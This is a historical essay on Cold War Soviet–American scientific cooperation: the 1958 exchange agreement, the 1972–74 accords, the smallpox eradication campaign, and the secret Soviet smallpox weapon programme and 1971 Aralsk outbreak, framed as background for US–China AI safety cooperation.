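# Soviet–American cooperation on smallpox, spaceflight and fusion, and what it implies for AI safety

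## Cold War rivalry and the channels for joint science

The Cold War was the contest for power between the United States and the Soviet Union that lasted from soon after the Second World War until Soviet power collapsed between 1989 and 1991. The two states led opposing alliances, backed opposite sides in wars abroad and aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. In the same decades they pooled vaccine and expertise in the campaign that wiped out smallpox, docked an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit in July 1975, and compared results in fusion research, which tries to produce energy from the reaction that powers the sun.

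The two governments allowed this cooperation despite their hostility, which is puzzling because joint work meant letting the rival's experts into laboratories and showing them equipment that might help them in other work. The United States and China now face a similar question about AI safety research.

### Four phases of the rivalry

Under Joseph Stalin, who died in March 1953, the Soviet Union allowed almost no scientific contact with the West. His eventual successor, Nikita Khrushchev, adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence", under which the two systems would still compete but would avoid war and could trade and talk. Medical exchanges began early. A severe polio outbreak in the Soviet Union prompted the two countries to exchange medical delegations in early 1956, according to a 1975 review of the joint science programmes by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO).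 The American virologist Albert Sabin also met the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov in 1956, and later sent him the virus strains for a new oral vaccine. Chumakov tested it on 10 million Soviet children in 1959, according to a 2021 Newsday article by four fellows of the Stanford U.S.-Russia Forum. The United States did not license the vaccine until 1962.

Relations remained tense during coexistence. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

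Détente, the easing of tension from about 1969 to 1979, took place under Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow and, at first, Richard Nixon in Washington. Byrnes (1976), in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, linked the Soviet shift to border fighting against China in 1969, the American withdrawal from Vietnam and a "desperate" need for Western science and technology. Byrnes had helped to run the American side of the university exchanges and held a low opinion of Soviet conduct in them, which colours the account. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, Brezhnev and Nixon signed the first limits on strategic weapons. They also signed a declaration of "Basic Principles", which called attempts to gain "unilateral advantage" inconsistent with good relations. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst, Horelick (1978), reproduced the declaration in *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements*.

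The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 began a period of renewed hostility. Relations reached a low point in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and began to improve when Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva in November 1985.

### The Lacy–Zarubin agreement of 1958

The main legal channel for scientific visits grew out of a 1955 meeting in Geneva, where the Western powers proposed a programme of wider contacts with the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rejected a multilateral programme but offered to turn parts of it into bilateral exchanges. On 27 January 1958 William Lacy, a special assistant for East–West exchanges, and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, signed an agreement on exchanges in culture, technology and education. It covered film, music and tourism as well as science and medicine.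 The two governments renewed it every two years at first and every three during détente, until renewal talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Reagan Library's *Agreement with the USSR on Contacts, Exchanges and Cooperation*.

In *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union*, Eisenhower (1958) hoped for "better understanding" between the two peoples. His administration was more hard-headed in private. In June 1956, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that Moscow wanted both technical information and precedents it could use on weaker countries (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 289th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1956). A draft policy paper that Lay circulated in *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council* presented exchanges as part of a policy to weaken international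 communism.

The two sides could trade because they wanted different things. Moscow cared most about technology, while Washington cared most about culture and information and often withheld approval of technical visits until the Soviets accepted exhibitions and the like, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history of the contacts between the two national academies of science. American officials also hoped that Soviet scientists who saw the United States would encourage their own country to become more like it.

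The Soviet side asked for a clause on exchanges between the academies, and the academies worked out their own agreement in 1959. At its height in the mid-1970s, this programme sent scientists abroad for 167 person-months a year in each direction. That is about fourteen people from each country working in the other at any one time, a small number for two such large scientific establishments. The two governments signed a separate memorandum on atomic energy exchanges in November 1959, three days after the first renewal of the main agreement, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the renewal.

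### The agreements of 1972–74

Under the 1958 system scientists mostly visited one another. In 1970 and 1971 American agencies began to explore whether the two countries could solve problems together instead, and the summits of the next three years turned the idea into eleven agreements between the governments. The GAO and Horelick between them give the full set:

| Signed | Fields |
|---|---|
| May 1972 | Science and technology; environmental protection; medical science and public health; space |
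| June 1973 | Agriculture; transportation; studies of the world ocean; peaceful uses of atomic energy |
| June 1974 | Energy; housing and other construction; artificial heart research |

The ten-year atomic energy agreement covered controlled fusion, fast-breeder reactors and research on the fundamental properties of matter.

The scientific agreements also served political purposes. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, written before the 1972 summit, Kissinger listed the agreements ready for announcement and said Nixon would probably want to sign the one on space in person. Nixon told Congress that habits of cooperation would give both countries a "steadily growing vested interest" in good relations. In *The Way to the Rubicon*, the historian Yungblud (2022) argues more cautiously that the agreements set the terms on which the superpowers would compete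 in these fields but did not guarantee that their political systems would grow more alike.

Under the science and technology agreement, a joint commission met alternately in Washington and Moscow. Its working groups proposed 54 topics, and the commission chose 28 of them in March 1973. By the end of that year it had approved 44 projects in nine fields. The agreement called for mutual benefit and reciprocity, with exchanges balanced overall rather than equal in every project.

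Actual research started slowly. In one water project, the American agency wrote to its Soviet counterpart on 21 May 1973 and did not have a translated reply until 30 September. In it, the Soviet agency proposed sending 22 people to the United States within weeks. The Americans postponed the visit because they wanted to see data before receiving delegations. The GAO concluded that the exchange of information under the agreements it examined had so far brought little technical benefit to the United States, though its evidence came from about the first eighteen months, and most projects had barely started.

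Oceanographers who worked under the 1973 agreement gave the Congressional Research Service (1977) more positive views. Arthur Maxwell of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution complained of unanswered letters and missed meetings, but judged that the Americans were probably getting as much as they gave in a large joint study of Atlantic currents. Warren Wooster of the University of Washington thought that scientists would have found ways to cooperate without any agreement. He considered it useful mainly on the Soviet side, where it made projects that scientists already wanted to do official.

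### United Nations bodies and scientists' own contacts

The World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency gave the Soviet Union and the United States a place to work together where neither was formally the other's guest. But other members of such bodies had different priorities. Wooster warned that the politics of developing countries could paralyse the UN's oceanographic commission, and that richer countries therefore got more done bilaterally. Nobody could eradicate smallpox without the poorer countries, however, because the disease survived mainly there.

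Scientists also built links of their own. Soviet and American researchers worked to a common timetable during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of observations organised by scientific unions. From 1981, members of the two countries' academies of sciences met privately to discuss nuclear arms. Such talks between experts without official standing are called Track 2.

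Many American scientists hoped the academies would give them a channel free of government. The National Research Council acknowledges that this did not happen, because Soviet institutes belonged to the state, American participants relied on federal money, and both governments controlled visas. Krasnyak (2020) even argues that the exchanges could not proceed without diplomatic supervision.

### Who had to approve a visit or a shipment

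An American laboratory could invite a Soviet scientist, but the State Department decided whether the visit went ahead. *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits*, by the intelligence officer Coriden, describes how a committee of the intelligence agencies estimated what the United States might learn or give away in each visit, and how the department weighed that advice against policy and propaganda considerations. The department also insisted on reciprocity, so a Soviet tour of an American plant required an American tour of a comparable Soviet site. Coriden thought this rule had opened Soviet installations that no American had visited before.

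The Defense Department could object as well. Byrnes lists the subjects the United States refused year after year, including high-speed gas dynamics, high-energy physics and computers. Exchanges in physics were fairly open at first. In the first year the State Department let a Soviet scholar work at the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American centres of nuclear weapons design. The next year Moscow refused a visa to a young physicist from Livermore. In August 1961 Washington offered to take more Soviet physicists if the Soviets would place a similar number of Americans. The Soviets did not answer, and Washington continued to turn Soviet physicists away.

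Even Americans who dealt with the Soviet system every week struggled to find out who was in charge, and Coriden admitted to guessing. The Academy of Sciences was the public face of scientific exchanges, and the Foreign Ministry handled most technical proposals. Officials who wanted foreign technology argued with others who feared for internal security, sometimes for six months over a single itinerary. The American universities' committee learned only in its fourth year that it should have been writing to the State Committee for Cultural Relations with Foreign Countries, which controlled access to universities and academies until the Foreign Ministry took over in December 1967. After one ministry accepted an American, another could still refuse the visa. Byrnes counts 55 refusals among 390 junior American scholars nominated between 1958 and 1969.

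A Soviet scientist who wanted to go abroad needed clearance from a commission of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and the KGB also influenced the decision. One scientist told the oral-history archive Centropa about losing the right to travel for six years after an interpreter's report, and regaining it through a former supervisor with standing in the Academy of Sciences. Sensitive questions went to the party's leaders. In *Note of Academician I. P. Bardin to N. S. Khrushchev* (1956), Bardin, then the Academy's acting president, asked the party leader what Soviet delegates might say about satellites at a conference that September. The party's ruling Presidium discussed the matter twice in August and let the delegates speak about satellite research "in general form".

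Goods and technical data needed permission too. In the United States, the Commerce Department licensed civilian exports and the State Department licensed arms and military technology. The Soviet state held a monopoly on foreign trade, so vaccine or laboratory equipment left the country only if the government decided to send it.

### The terms of the argument

American critics of the exchanges feared technology transfer, the passing of know-how or equipment to another country, whether intended or not. The National Science Foundation told the GAO that it had slowed the joint computer projects to prevent a one-way flow of computer technology to the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Scientific and Cultural Exchange* describes an earlier case in which the State Department held up a Soviet visit to a computer centre at New York University because Moscow had refused to include automation specialists in the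 official exchange.

The fear was greatest for dual-use knowledge, which has both civilian and military uses. A rocket that can put a weather satellite into orbit, for example, can also carry a warhead. How much leaked through science is hard to establish. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the report of a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, found that the Soviets had acquired a great deal of militarily relevant technology, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant part of it. The panel cautioned that larger losses could still follow, even though few had been detected.

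Relative gains are what one side gains compared with its rival. American coordinators who knew something of Soviet work in their fields told the GAO that they expected mutual gains from four projects, gains that favoured the Soviets from two, and gains that heavily favoured the Soviets from two more. A project that favoured the Soviets could still leave the United States better off than no project, so whether to go ahead depended on how much the difference in gains mattered. The auditors thought political considerations might justify accepting the smaller gain.

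A shared threat is a danger that harms both rivals, whichever is ahead. Polio paralysed both Soviet and American children, and a lead in missiles could not protect them. Such a threat reduces the worry about relative gains but does not remove it, because the methods used against a disease may also have military uses.

Insulation is the degree to which a joint effort continues unharmed while the partners' wider relations worsen. The academic exchange had little insulation in the summer of 1960, when the Soviet government expelled two American scholars during the trial of the U-2 pilot and the Soviet Academy postponed visits by others. The exchanges as a whole ran unbroken from 1958 until the Soviet Union dissolved, as Krasnyak writes, but parts of them did stop. The Soviet government, unsettled by events in Czechoslovakia, let its exchange with the American Atomic Energy Commission lapse for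 two years in 1967–68.

These early experiences suggest five questions to ask about smallpox, spaceflight, fusion and nuclear safety. The first is what each government wanted from the work. The 1958 agreement worked although the two sides had different aims, so shared goals may matter less than they seem to. The second is what each side had to reveal, the issue on which cooperation in high-energy physics stalled. The third is who ran the work and how it was funded. Six of the eleven coordinators whom the GAO asked about funding thought theirs was inadequate, while the joint space project, which had its own budget, was overcoming the same obstacles of language and distrust. The fourth is who got the credit. Presidents and general secretaries wanted it as much as scientists did, and it could make a project worth protecting or worth cancelling. The fifth is whether the work stopped, shrank or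 continued when relations soured, and who made that decision.

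## Smallpox eradication, 1958–1980

American and Soviet doctors had shared a polio vaccine before they took up smallpox. Jonas Salk's vaccine, made from killed virus, came into wide use in the United States in 1955. Albert Sabin had an oral vaccine made from live, weakened virus, but he could not easily test it at home because so many American children had received Salk's injections. The Soviet Union still had many unprotected children, and Mikhail Chumakov tested Sabin's vaccine there. The trial gave the Soviet health service a vaccine, and American children later benefited too.

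Two scientists could arrange that exchange once their governments allowed it. Eradicating smallpox required a campaign that reached every country where the disease survived. Nearly nine years passed between the first Soviet proposal and a properly funded programme.

### Why smallpox and not malaria

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, spread mainly through close contact with someone who was visibly ill. After ten to fourteen days without symptoms, the patient developed a high fever and then a rash of pustules. The most common form killed about 30 per cent of those who caught it and left survivors scarred. In 1967 there were 10 to 15 million cases and about 2 million deaths, according to *Eradicating Smallpox*, a Harvard teaching case (Rosenberg, Ahmad and Weintraub, 2022).

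The smallpox virus had no animal host, so once it stopped passing between people it could not return from the wild, as yellow fever can. Nearly everyone without immunity who caught it fell ill, and only people with symptoms passed it on, so health workers could follow an outbreak by looking for the rash. They cannot track polio or tuberculosis by symptoms alone, because people can carry either disease without having any.

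A vaccine had existed since 1796, but the liquid form spoiled without refrigeration. Freeze-drying turned the vaccine into a powder that vaccinators mixed with liquid just before use. A good batch still worked after four weeks at 37°C, so vaccinators could carry it to villages without electricity.

Malaria had none of these advantages. As Manela (2010) explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, a history of the smallpox campaign's place in the Cold War, mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite between people. The World Health Organization (WHO) had therefore tried since 1955 to stop transmission by killing mosquitoes with the insecticide DDT. As sprayers used more DDT, resistant mosquitoes became more common, and by the early 1960s critics were also attacking DDT for its effect on wildlife.

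Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that no country gets the full benefit until every country has eliminated the disease. A country that had rid itself of smallpox still had to vaccinate its people while travellers could bring the virus back. *Smallpox Eradication*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States was spending $15–20 million a year on this in the 1960s, with a vaccine that occasionally caused serious harm. Both superpowers therefore stood to gain from the end of smallpox in India or Ethiopia, whoever ended it.

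### The Soviet proposal of 1958

Brock Chisholm, the WHO's first director-general, proposed eradicating smallpox in 1953. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting at which member states set the WHO's policy, rejected the proposal as unrealistic in 1955. That same year it approved a campaign to eradicate malaria almost without dissent, although malaria was harder and more expensive to eradicate. The Soviet Union took no part in these decisions because it had walked out of the WHO in the late 1940s, complaining that too little of the WHO's money went to Eastern Europe.

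Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the idea of eradicating smallpox at the 1958 World Health Assembly in Minneapolis. No Soviet delegation had attended an Assembly since the WHO was founded ten years earlier, and Manela treats the visit as a product of Khrushchev's "peaceful coexistence". Zhdanov began by complimenting his American hosts, quoting Thomas Jefferson's prediction that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

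His argument was mainly about cost. Lenin had made vaccination compulsory in 1919, and the Soviet Union had stopped the disease within its borders by 1936, but infected travellers kept bringing it back from Iran and Afghanistan. Manela puts these imported infections at hundreds of cases a year. The campaign's official history, *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* (Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues, 1988), gives a lower figure of 537 cases in the eight years from 1950 to 1957. Either way, the Soviet health service had to keep vaccinating a vast population against a disease it had eliminated. Zhdanov argued that the world's governments were spending more on permanent protection than it would cost to wipe out the virus where it survived. He proposed mass vaccination in every affected country, compulsory where possible, and thought it would take ten years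 at most. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine a year.

Moscow also had political reasons. The malaria programme depended on American money and had no role for the Soviet Union, whose officials saw it, with some justification, as a way to extend American influence in poor countries. A smallpox programme would give the Soviet Union a campaign of its own. Bhattacharya and Campani (2019), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, found that Soviet officials had circulated a first draft of their proposal inside the WHO three months before the Assembly debated it. That draft asked for a special section at headquarters to support smallpox work, but the request was missing from the version that reached the Assembly.

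Most delegates liked the idea, though Australia and Switzerland wanted the affected countries to commit resources first. The Assembly asked for a study, and in 1959 it adopted eradication as a goal. Fenner and colleagues describe the vote as unanimous. Rosenberg and colleagues give a margin of two votes, possibly through confusion with a close budget vote in 1966.

The American delegation kept quiet in the 1959 debate. A briefing paper for Khrushchev's September visit to the United States suggested that American officials point to the malaria programme and welcome Soviet support for it. The United States did not oppose smallpox eradication outright, but as the WHO's largest donor it could leave the smallpox programme unfunded by doing nothing.

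### The starved years

The new programme had between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. One medical officer and a secretary ran it from Geneva, while the WHO's malaria division had 28 professional staff at headquarters alone. From 1960 to 1966, the WHO spent 0.2 per cent of its regular budget on smallpox.

Soviet delegates complained about this almost every year. In 1962 Svetlana Marennikova regretted that the WHO had not accepted all the specialists the Soviet Union had offered, and an assistant director-general replied that the programme had little need for experts. A year later Zhdanov said that the WHO was "far from having done everything possible".

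The Soviet Union sent most of the vaccine it donated directly to other countries rather than through the WHO. By the end of 1963 the WHO had received a total of 25 million Soviet doses, as much as Zhdanov had offered for a single year. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was sending India about 100 million doses a year under a bilateral agreement. The Soviet Union bypassed the WHO partly because the organisation had to send samples of each batch to a reference laboratory before accepting it, and the results often took between six and eighteen months. Direct gifts arrived faster and also made clear to the Indian government who had sent them.

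American policy had begun to soften before any president took an interest. In 1963 the American delegate C. L. Williams argued that the WHO should pay for smallpox work from its regular budget instead of waiting for donations. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union and four other countries sponsored a resolution demanding a proper plan.

Smallpox was also retreating in these years. Fenner and colleagues later worked out that it was endemic (circulating continuously) in 59 countries and territories in 1959 and in 31 by 1967. China, which was not then a WHO member, stopped transmission around 1961, but the WHO learned of this only in the late 1970s. India and Pakistan ran pilot campaigns in 1960 and 1961 and used the results to plan national ones. Bhattacharya and Campani cite this record against the common account that little happened until Americans arrived in the mid-1960s, and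 they are right that the later programme built on the work of national health services. But most of the people still at risk lived in places such as India, East Pakistan and Nigeria, where the existing effort was failing.

### Johnson's reversal

American public health experts changed their minds before the White House did. In 1962 James Watt of the Public Health Service asked colleagues which disease the United States should help eradicate, and several named smallpox. One thought eradication was "almost certainly" possible for smallpox but only "perhaps" possible for malaria.

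The political opening came in 1965. The United Nations had declared it International Cooperation Year, the WHO had made smallpox the theme of World Health Day, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted to show goodwill without spending much. On 18 May, while the Assembly was meeting in Geneva, Johnson announced that the United States would work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975", but he did not commit a specific sum.

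Johnson presented the pledge as a way to rise above the Cold War, while other officials promoted health aid at home as a way to win it. "The best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty," one of them said in a speech that set aside "soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood". Johnson made his promise in the spring when American combat troops were arriving in Vietnam, about four years before détente began, although CSIS links the campaign to détente. Both governments had joined the campaign to compete for the same audience in Asia and Africa, and the programme could make use of their rivalry.

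Johnson's pledge left open who would pay. In 1966 the WHO's director-general, the Brazilian malaria specialist Marcolino Candau, asked the Assembly for $2.4 million for smallpox as part of a 16 per cent increase in the WHO's total budget. The United States, a year after the pledge, proposed a lower ceiling, as did France. Developing countries outvoted them, and the budget reached the required two-thirds majority by a handful of votes, the narrowest margin for a budget in the WHO's history.

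Donald A. Henderson, who ran the programme from 1966, remembered Candau as an opponent who manoeuvred to derail it, but Isao Arita, Henderson's deputy and successor, remembered Candau defending it. Manela's archival evidence puts him somewhere between these accounts. Candau feared a second embarrassment after the malaria failure, and he seems to have set the price high so that the rich countries would either pay for the campaign or drop it. Senior WHO officials also insisted that an American lead the programme, so that the United States would be responsible for it.

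### Henderson and the Soviet delegation

Henderson had headed disease surveillance at the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the American public health agency in Atlanta. He moved to Geneva in late 1966, and the American government kept paying his salary for the next eleven years. Soviet officials objected to the appointment at first, because the programme had been their idea and they thought a Russian should run it.

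Henderson needed Soviet vaccine because no other country could make enough. At the Assembly the following May, he asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to continue the donations. In Henderson's recollection, Venediktov replied that "we have checked you out and are now confident that you are honest", and promised full support. Venediktov could not formally guarantee vaccine for more than a year at a time, but he explained that once a quota entered the Soviet economic plan, factories were likely to meet it every year.

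*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* (Fenner and colleagues) describes a 1967 survey which found that much of the vaccine from developing countries, and some from industrialised ones, was below the international standard. Some Soviet doses did not work. Henderson could cite a requirement, inserted in 1958 by the WHO official Milton Siegel, that any vaccine the organisation accepted be of acceptable quality. After 1967 the smallpox staff applied it to every dose in a WHO-supported programme, including vaccine that the Soviet Union gave directly to other governments. Soviet producers therefore had to meet the same standard as everyone else, and laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada, not the United States, tested their vaccine.

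Henderson raised problems privately with his Soviet counterparts and credited the Soviet Union with starting the programme whenever he spoke about it. He flew to Moscow in July 1967 to discuss the programme, and he worked with Soviet officials to vet Soviet candidates for jobs in it. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, he told his superior at the WHO that relations with the Soviets were "most satisfactory". He wrote that time and persistence would resolve any difficulties, which should "not be openly discussed".

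 He wrote this two months after Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia, and the invasion seems to have left the programme's dealings with Moscow untouched.

The two countries also shared the laboratory work. Specimens from the field that needed advanced analysis went to either the CDC in Atlanta or the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow. The Russian virologist Sandakhchiev, in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, called these the campaign's principal research centres and recalled that each country suspected the other of misusing such research. The Soviet state was in fact secretly developing smallpox as a weapon at the time.

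American and Soviet diplomats put pressure on the same governments. Henderson briefed both delegations before each World Health Assembly, and they kept smallpox on the agenda so that he could embarrass countries that had made too little progress. When a health ministry or a WHO regional office delayed, he asked the local American and Soviet embassies to help. Governments used to playing one superpower off against the other had little opportunity to do so over smallpox.

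Henderson told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization in 2008 that both countries had cooperated fully, and in a 1998 article he could remember only one real failure of cooperation. In the last years of the campaign, a Swedish doctor had encouraged colleagues with a passage about the "final inch" of a task from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Ivan Ladnyi, the Soviet co-author of the campaign's official history, refused to allow any mention of it in the book.

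Manela, who worked in the WHO's archives, thinks Henderson overstated the harmony and calls the relationship "more fraught and fragile". The article gives few examples beyond the quarrel over the appointment and the bad vaccine, so it is hard to tell how much more trouble there was. But the 1968 memorandum is a reason to distrust the harmonious account, because Henderson had made it a policy to keep disputes quiet, and he and Ladnyi both went on to write the official history. Vaccine deliveries continued despite the disputes.

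### From mass vaccination to surveillance

The 1959 plan was to vaccinate 80 per cent of the people in each affected country. Parts of India recorded more vaccinations than this target required but still had smallpox, and in 1964 a WHO expert committee concluded that the target must be everybody. But the records were misleading, because some people had been vaccinated repeatedly, some vaccinations had not produced immunity, and some reports were false.

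Henderson brought another method, disease surveillance, from the CDC, where Alexander Langmuir had developed it since 1949. Karel Raška, the epidemiologist who headed the WHO's communicable diseases division, had promoted the same approach in his native Czechoslovakia. Zhdanov's 1958 report had mentioned an English precedent, the Leicester system, in which officials found and isolated patients. The idea therefore had supporters on both sides of the Cold War.

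Under the strategy of surveillance and containment, local clinics reported every smallpox case each week. A team then went to the outbreak, looked for other cases and vaccinated the people around each patient. The programme began to measure success by the number of cases and infected countries instead of the number of vaccinations. Counting cases was hard because health services in the mid-1960s were reporting only about 1 per cent of them.

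The method had an early test in eastern Nigeria, where vaccine was short. William Foege, an American doctor working there, sent runners to find out which villages had smallpox. His team vaccinated the households around each case, then used the remaining doses where the disease seemed likely to spread next, mostly in centres of trade. The outbreaks subsided within two or three weeks. Infection usually required long face-to-face contact during the first days of the rash, so a small ring of immune people could stop the spread. By 1970 smallpox had disappeared from the 20 countries of the American-backed programme in western and central Africa.

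The bifurcated needle, a short steel rod with two prongs that held a drop of vaccine between them, came into use in 1968. It needed about a quarter of the usual amount of vaccine and cost half a cent, and a villager could learn to use it in fifteen minutes.

### Who paid and who supplied the vaccine

Published totals for the campaign differ because they cover different things. Fenner and colleagues put international spending from 1967 to 1979 at about $98 million, and Manela uses the same figure. The $64 million in the CSIS study covers only gifts from governments and private donors, and leaves out about $34 million from the WHO's regular budget and about $2 million from other UN bodies. The three amounts total slightly more than $98 million, apparently because the WHO had not spent all the gifts by the end of 1979.

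The gifts divide as follows, in millions of dollars, with donated vaccine and equipment at the value the donors gave them:

| Donor | Through the WHO's smallpox fund | Directly to countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.6 | 17.4 | 25.0 |
| Sweden | 15.7 | 0 | 15.7 |
| Soviet Union | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| All others | 13.5 | 1.6 | 15.1 |
| Total | 40.3 | 24.3 | 64.6 |

Manela describes the American $25 million as payments to the programme's account, but more than two-thirds of it went directly to countries, chiefly in western and central Africa. CSIS puts American spending at $32 million but does not break the figure down, and the difference remains unexplained. The United States could recover $25 million in less than two years once routine vaccination at home became unnecessary.

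The Soviet Union gave most of the vaccine donated for smallpox eradication, but its share of all the vaccine was well below the four-fifths that Manela's figures suggest. CSIS credits it with 1.4 billion doses, which is what it gave directly to other countries between 1958 and 1979. Manela adds the 298 million doses that went through the WHO, for a total of nearly 1.7 billion out of about 2 billion used in the campaign. But the 2 billion leaves out vaccine made by laboratories in the affected regions, which by 1971 were producing about 250 million doses a year.

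The table, however, understates the monetary value of the Soviet contribution. Donors valued their vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, while production in industrialised countries cost $30–40. At that cost, the 1.7 billion Soviet doses would have been worth $51–68 million, at least twice the American gifts. The comparison is rough, since Soviet costs may have been lower and many doses date from before 1967.

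The superpowers' support was not enough to fund the programme. In February 1976, when smallpox was known to survive only in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that he had no money to continue there beyond April or May. UNICEF, disappointed by the malaria eradication campaign, had stopped contributing after 1972. Sweden kept the work in India going with more than $9 million between 1974 and 1976, and joined Norway and Denmark in paying for much of the work in Bangladesh.

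### Local staff and the use of force

More than 150,000 health workers took part in the campaign, the vast majority of them from the affected countries. The United States sent just over 100 technical staff through the WHO. Henderson told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization that the international team were mainly catalysts and that the countries "actually did the job".

National governments also kept control of the work. In India, Bhattacharya and Campani write, foreign advisers struggled to dictate terms to the central and state authorities. Brazil had neglected smallpox in the 1950s, but the military government that seized power in 1964 took up eradication to gain international recognition. In Afghanistan, vaccinators had to reach women in seclusion and persuade traditional practitioners, who deliberately infected people with material from smallpox scabs, to use vaccine instead.

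Some people refused vaccination. A study in Dahomey and Togo found that traditional beliefs explained little of the resistance. People in remote places associated officials with taxes and conscription, and distrusted vaccinators who arrived with officials. Henderson suggested to an Indian colleague that lazy health officers had invented most of the stories of resistance.

Refusals mattered more under containment than under mass vaccination, because a campaign aiming for 80 per cent coverage could leave a reluctant family alone, while one unprotected household beside a patient could keep an outbreak going. In South Asia between 1973 and 1975, vaccinators used persuasion, payment, legal threats and sometimes physical force. The American doctor Lawrence Brilliant recalled leading a team that broke into a tribal leader's house in southern Bihar at night. The man believed that his religion required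 him to refuse, and the team vaccinated him after a violent struggle. A 1974 Indian training document told staff to persist with people who refused and to report them to higher authorities.

Manela concludes that such force was unusual and that no organised movement against vaccination appeared anywhere during the campaign. But isolated villagers had few ways to organise or leave a record, so the absence of a movement is weak evidence that they consented. The agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not protect them, since both governments were pressing for faster results.

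### The last cases

The campaign ended in the Horn of Africa. The American Public Health Service spent nearly $2 million to lease helicopters for Ethiopia from 1974 to 1977, and vaccinators negotiated with the armed groups that controlled the ground. Smallpox spread back into Somalia in 1976, and the last person to catch it naturally fell ill there in 1977. After a two-year search found no more cases, an international commission certified in December 1979 that the disease was gone. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the same month. Détente was over by the time the World Health Assembly celebrated the achievement in May 1980, but the joint work was finished and no longer depended on it.

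## The Soviet smallpox weapon programme

While the Soviet health ministry was giving vaccine to other countries, the defence ministry was developing variola as a weapon. In 1954 the military took over an institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, because Soviet leaders were worried about American work on biological weapons. Its scientists first studied better ways to immunise people against smallpox, but during the 1960s they received orders to make weapons from viruses, including variola. This account comes from *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002), which relies for the 1960s on Ken Alibek, a senior official of the programme who defected in 1992. Alibek joined the programme only in the 1970s, so he knew about the earlier work second-hand.

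The Soviet Union set up a biological weapons programme by secret decree in 1928, before the Cold War. The government told the civilian health commissariat, which later became the health ministry, to carry out work for the military. From 1939, General Smirnov headed the army directorate that ran the programme. He became minister of health in 1947 and later led the defence ministry's biological directorate until 1985. The ministry that sent Viktor Zhdanov to propose eradication in 1958 therefore had a long history of serving the weapon programme, though this does not show that Zhdanov knew what the military was doing with variola.

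### The outbreak at Aralsk

The Soviet military tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people in Kazakhstan, stood on the sea's northern shore. In July 1971 a research ship, the *Lev Berg*, left Aralsk to study how irrigation projects were damaging the sea. A 24-year-old fisheries scientist on board came home on 11 August and went to bed with a fever, then developed a rash. A local doctor prescribed antibiotics and aspirin, and she recovered.

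Her nine-year-old brother fell ill on 27 August, and a second doctor diagnosed hives. Neither doctor had much reason to suspect smallpox, because the Soviet Union had not recorded a case for ten years. Hospital doctors recognised the disease on 21 September in a young woman who was probably the boy's schoolteacher. Ten people caught smallpox and three died: the young woman and two babies, none of whom had been vaccinated.

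The authorities then quickly stopped almost all transport in and out of the city, isolated hundreds of people who might have caught the virus, and searched house to house for cases. They vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in less than two weeks. The outbreak ended in early October.

International rules required the Soviet government to report the outbreak to the WHO, but the government kept it secret. A laboratory in Moscow had confirmed the diagnosis. It was probably the Institute for Viral Preparations, which was also analysing specimens for the eradication campaign. If so, scientists who were helping the WHO find every remaining case of smallpox knew about ten cases that their government was hiding.

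### How the outbreak became known

In November 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a former chief sanitary physician of the Soviet Union, told a Moscow newspaper that the military had tested smallpox on Vozrozhdeniye Island. He said that a research ship had come too close, and that a technician on deck had caught the virus and taken it home to Aralsk. When Burgasov told Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, Andropov ordered that nobody mention it again. Alibek passed the story on to a US House committee, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2002).

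That winter Bakyt Atshabar, the director of a Kazakh disease institute, gave American researchers a copy of the secret report that Soviet health officials had written in 1971. The researchers published a translation in June 2002. An announcement, *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002), said that the outbreak "may have originated" in a weapon test and that, if it did, it was the first evidence that such a test had killed civilians.

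Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argued in an analysis published with the translation that a weapon test had infected the scientist. The Soviet officials had concluded that she caught smallpox ashore, at one of two ports the ship visited on 29 and 31 July, and fell ill on 6 August. But smallpox usually takes 11 to 15 days to cause symptoms, so if she fell ill on 6 August, she would have caught it before the ship reached either port.

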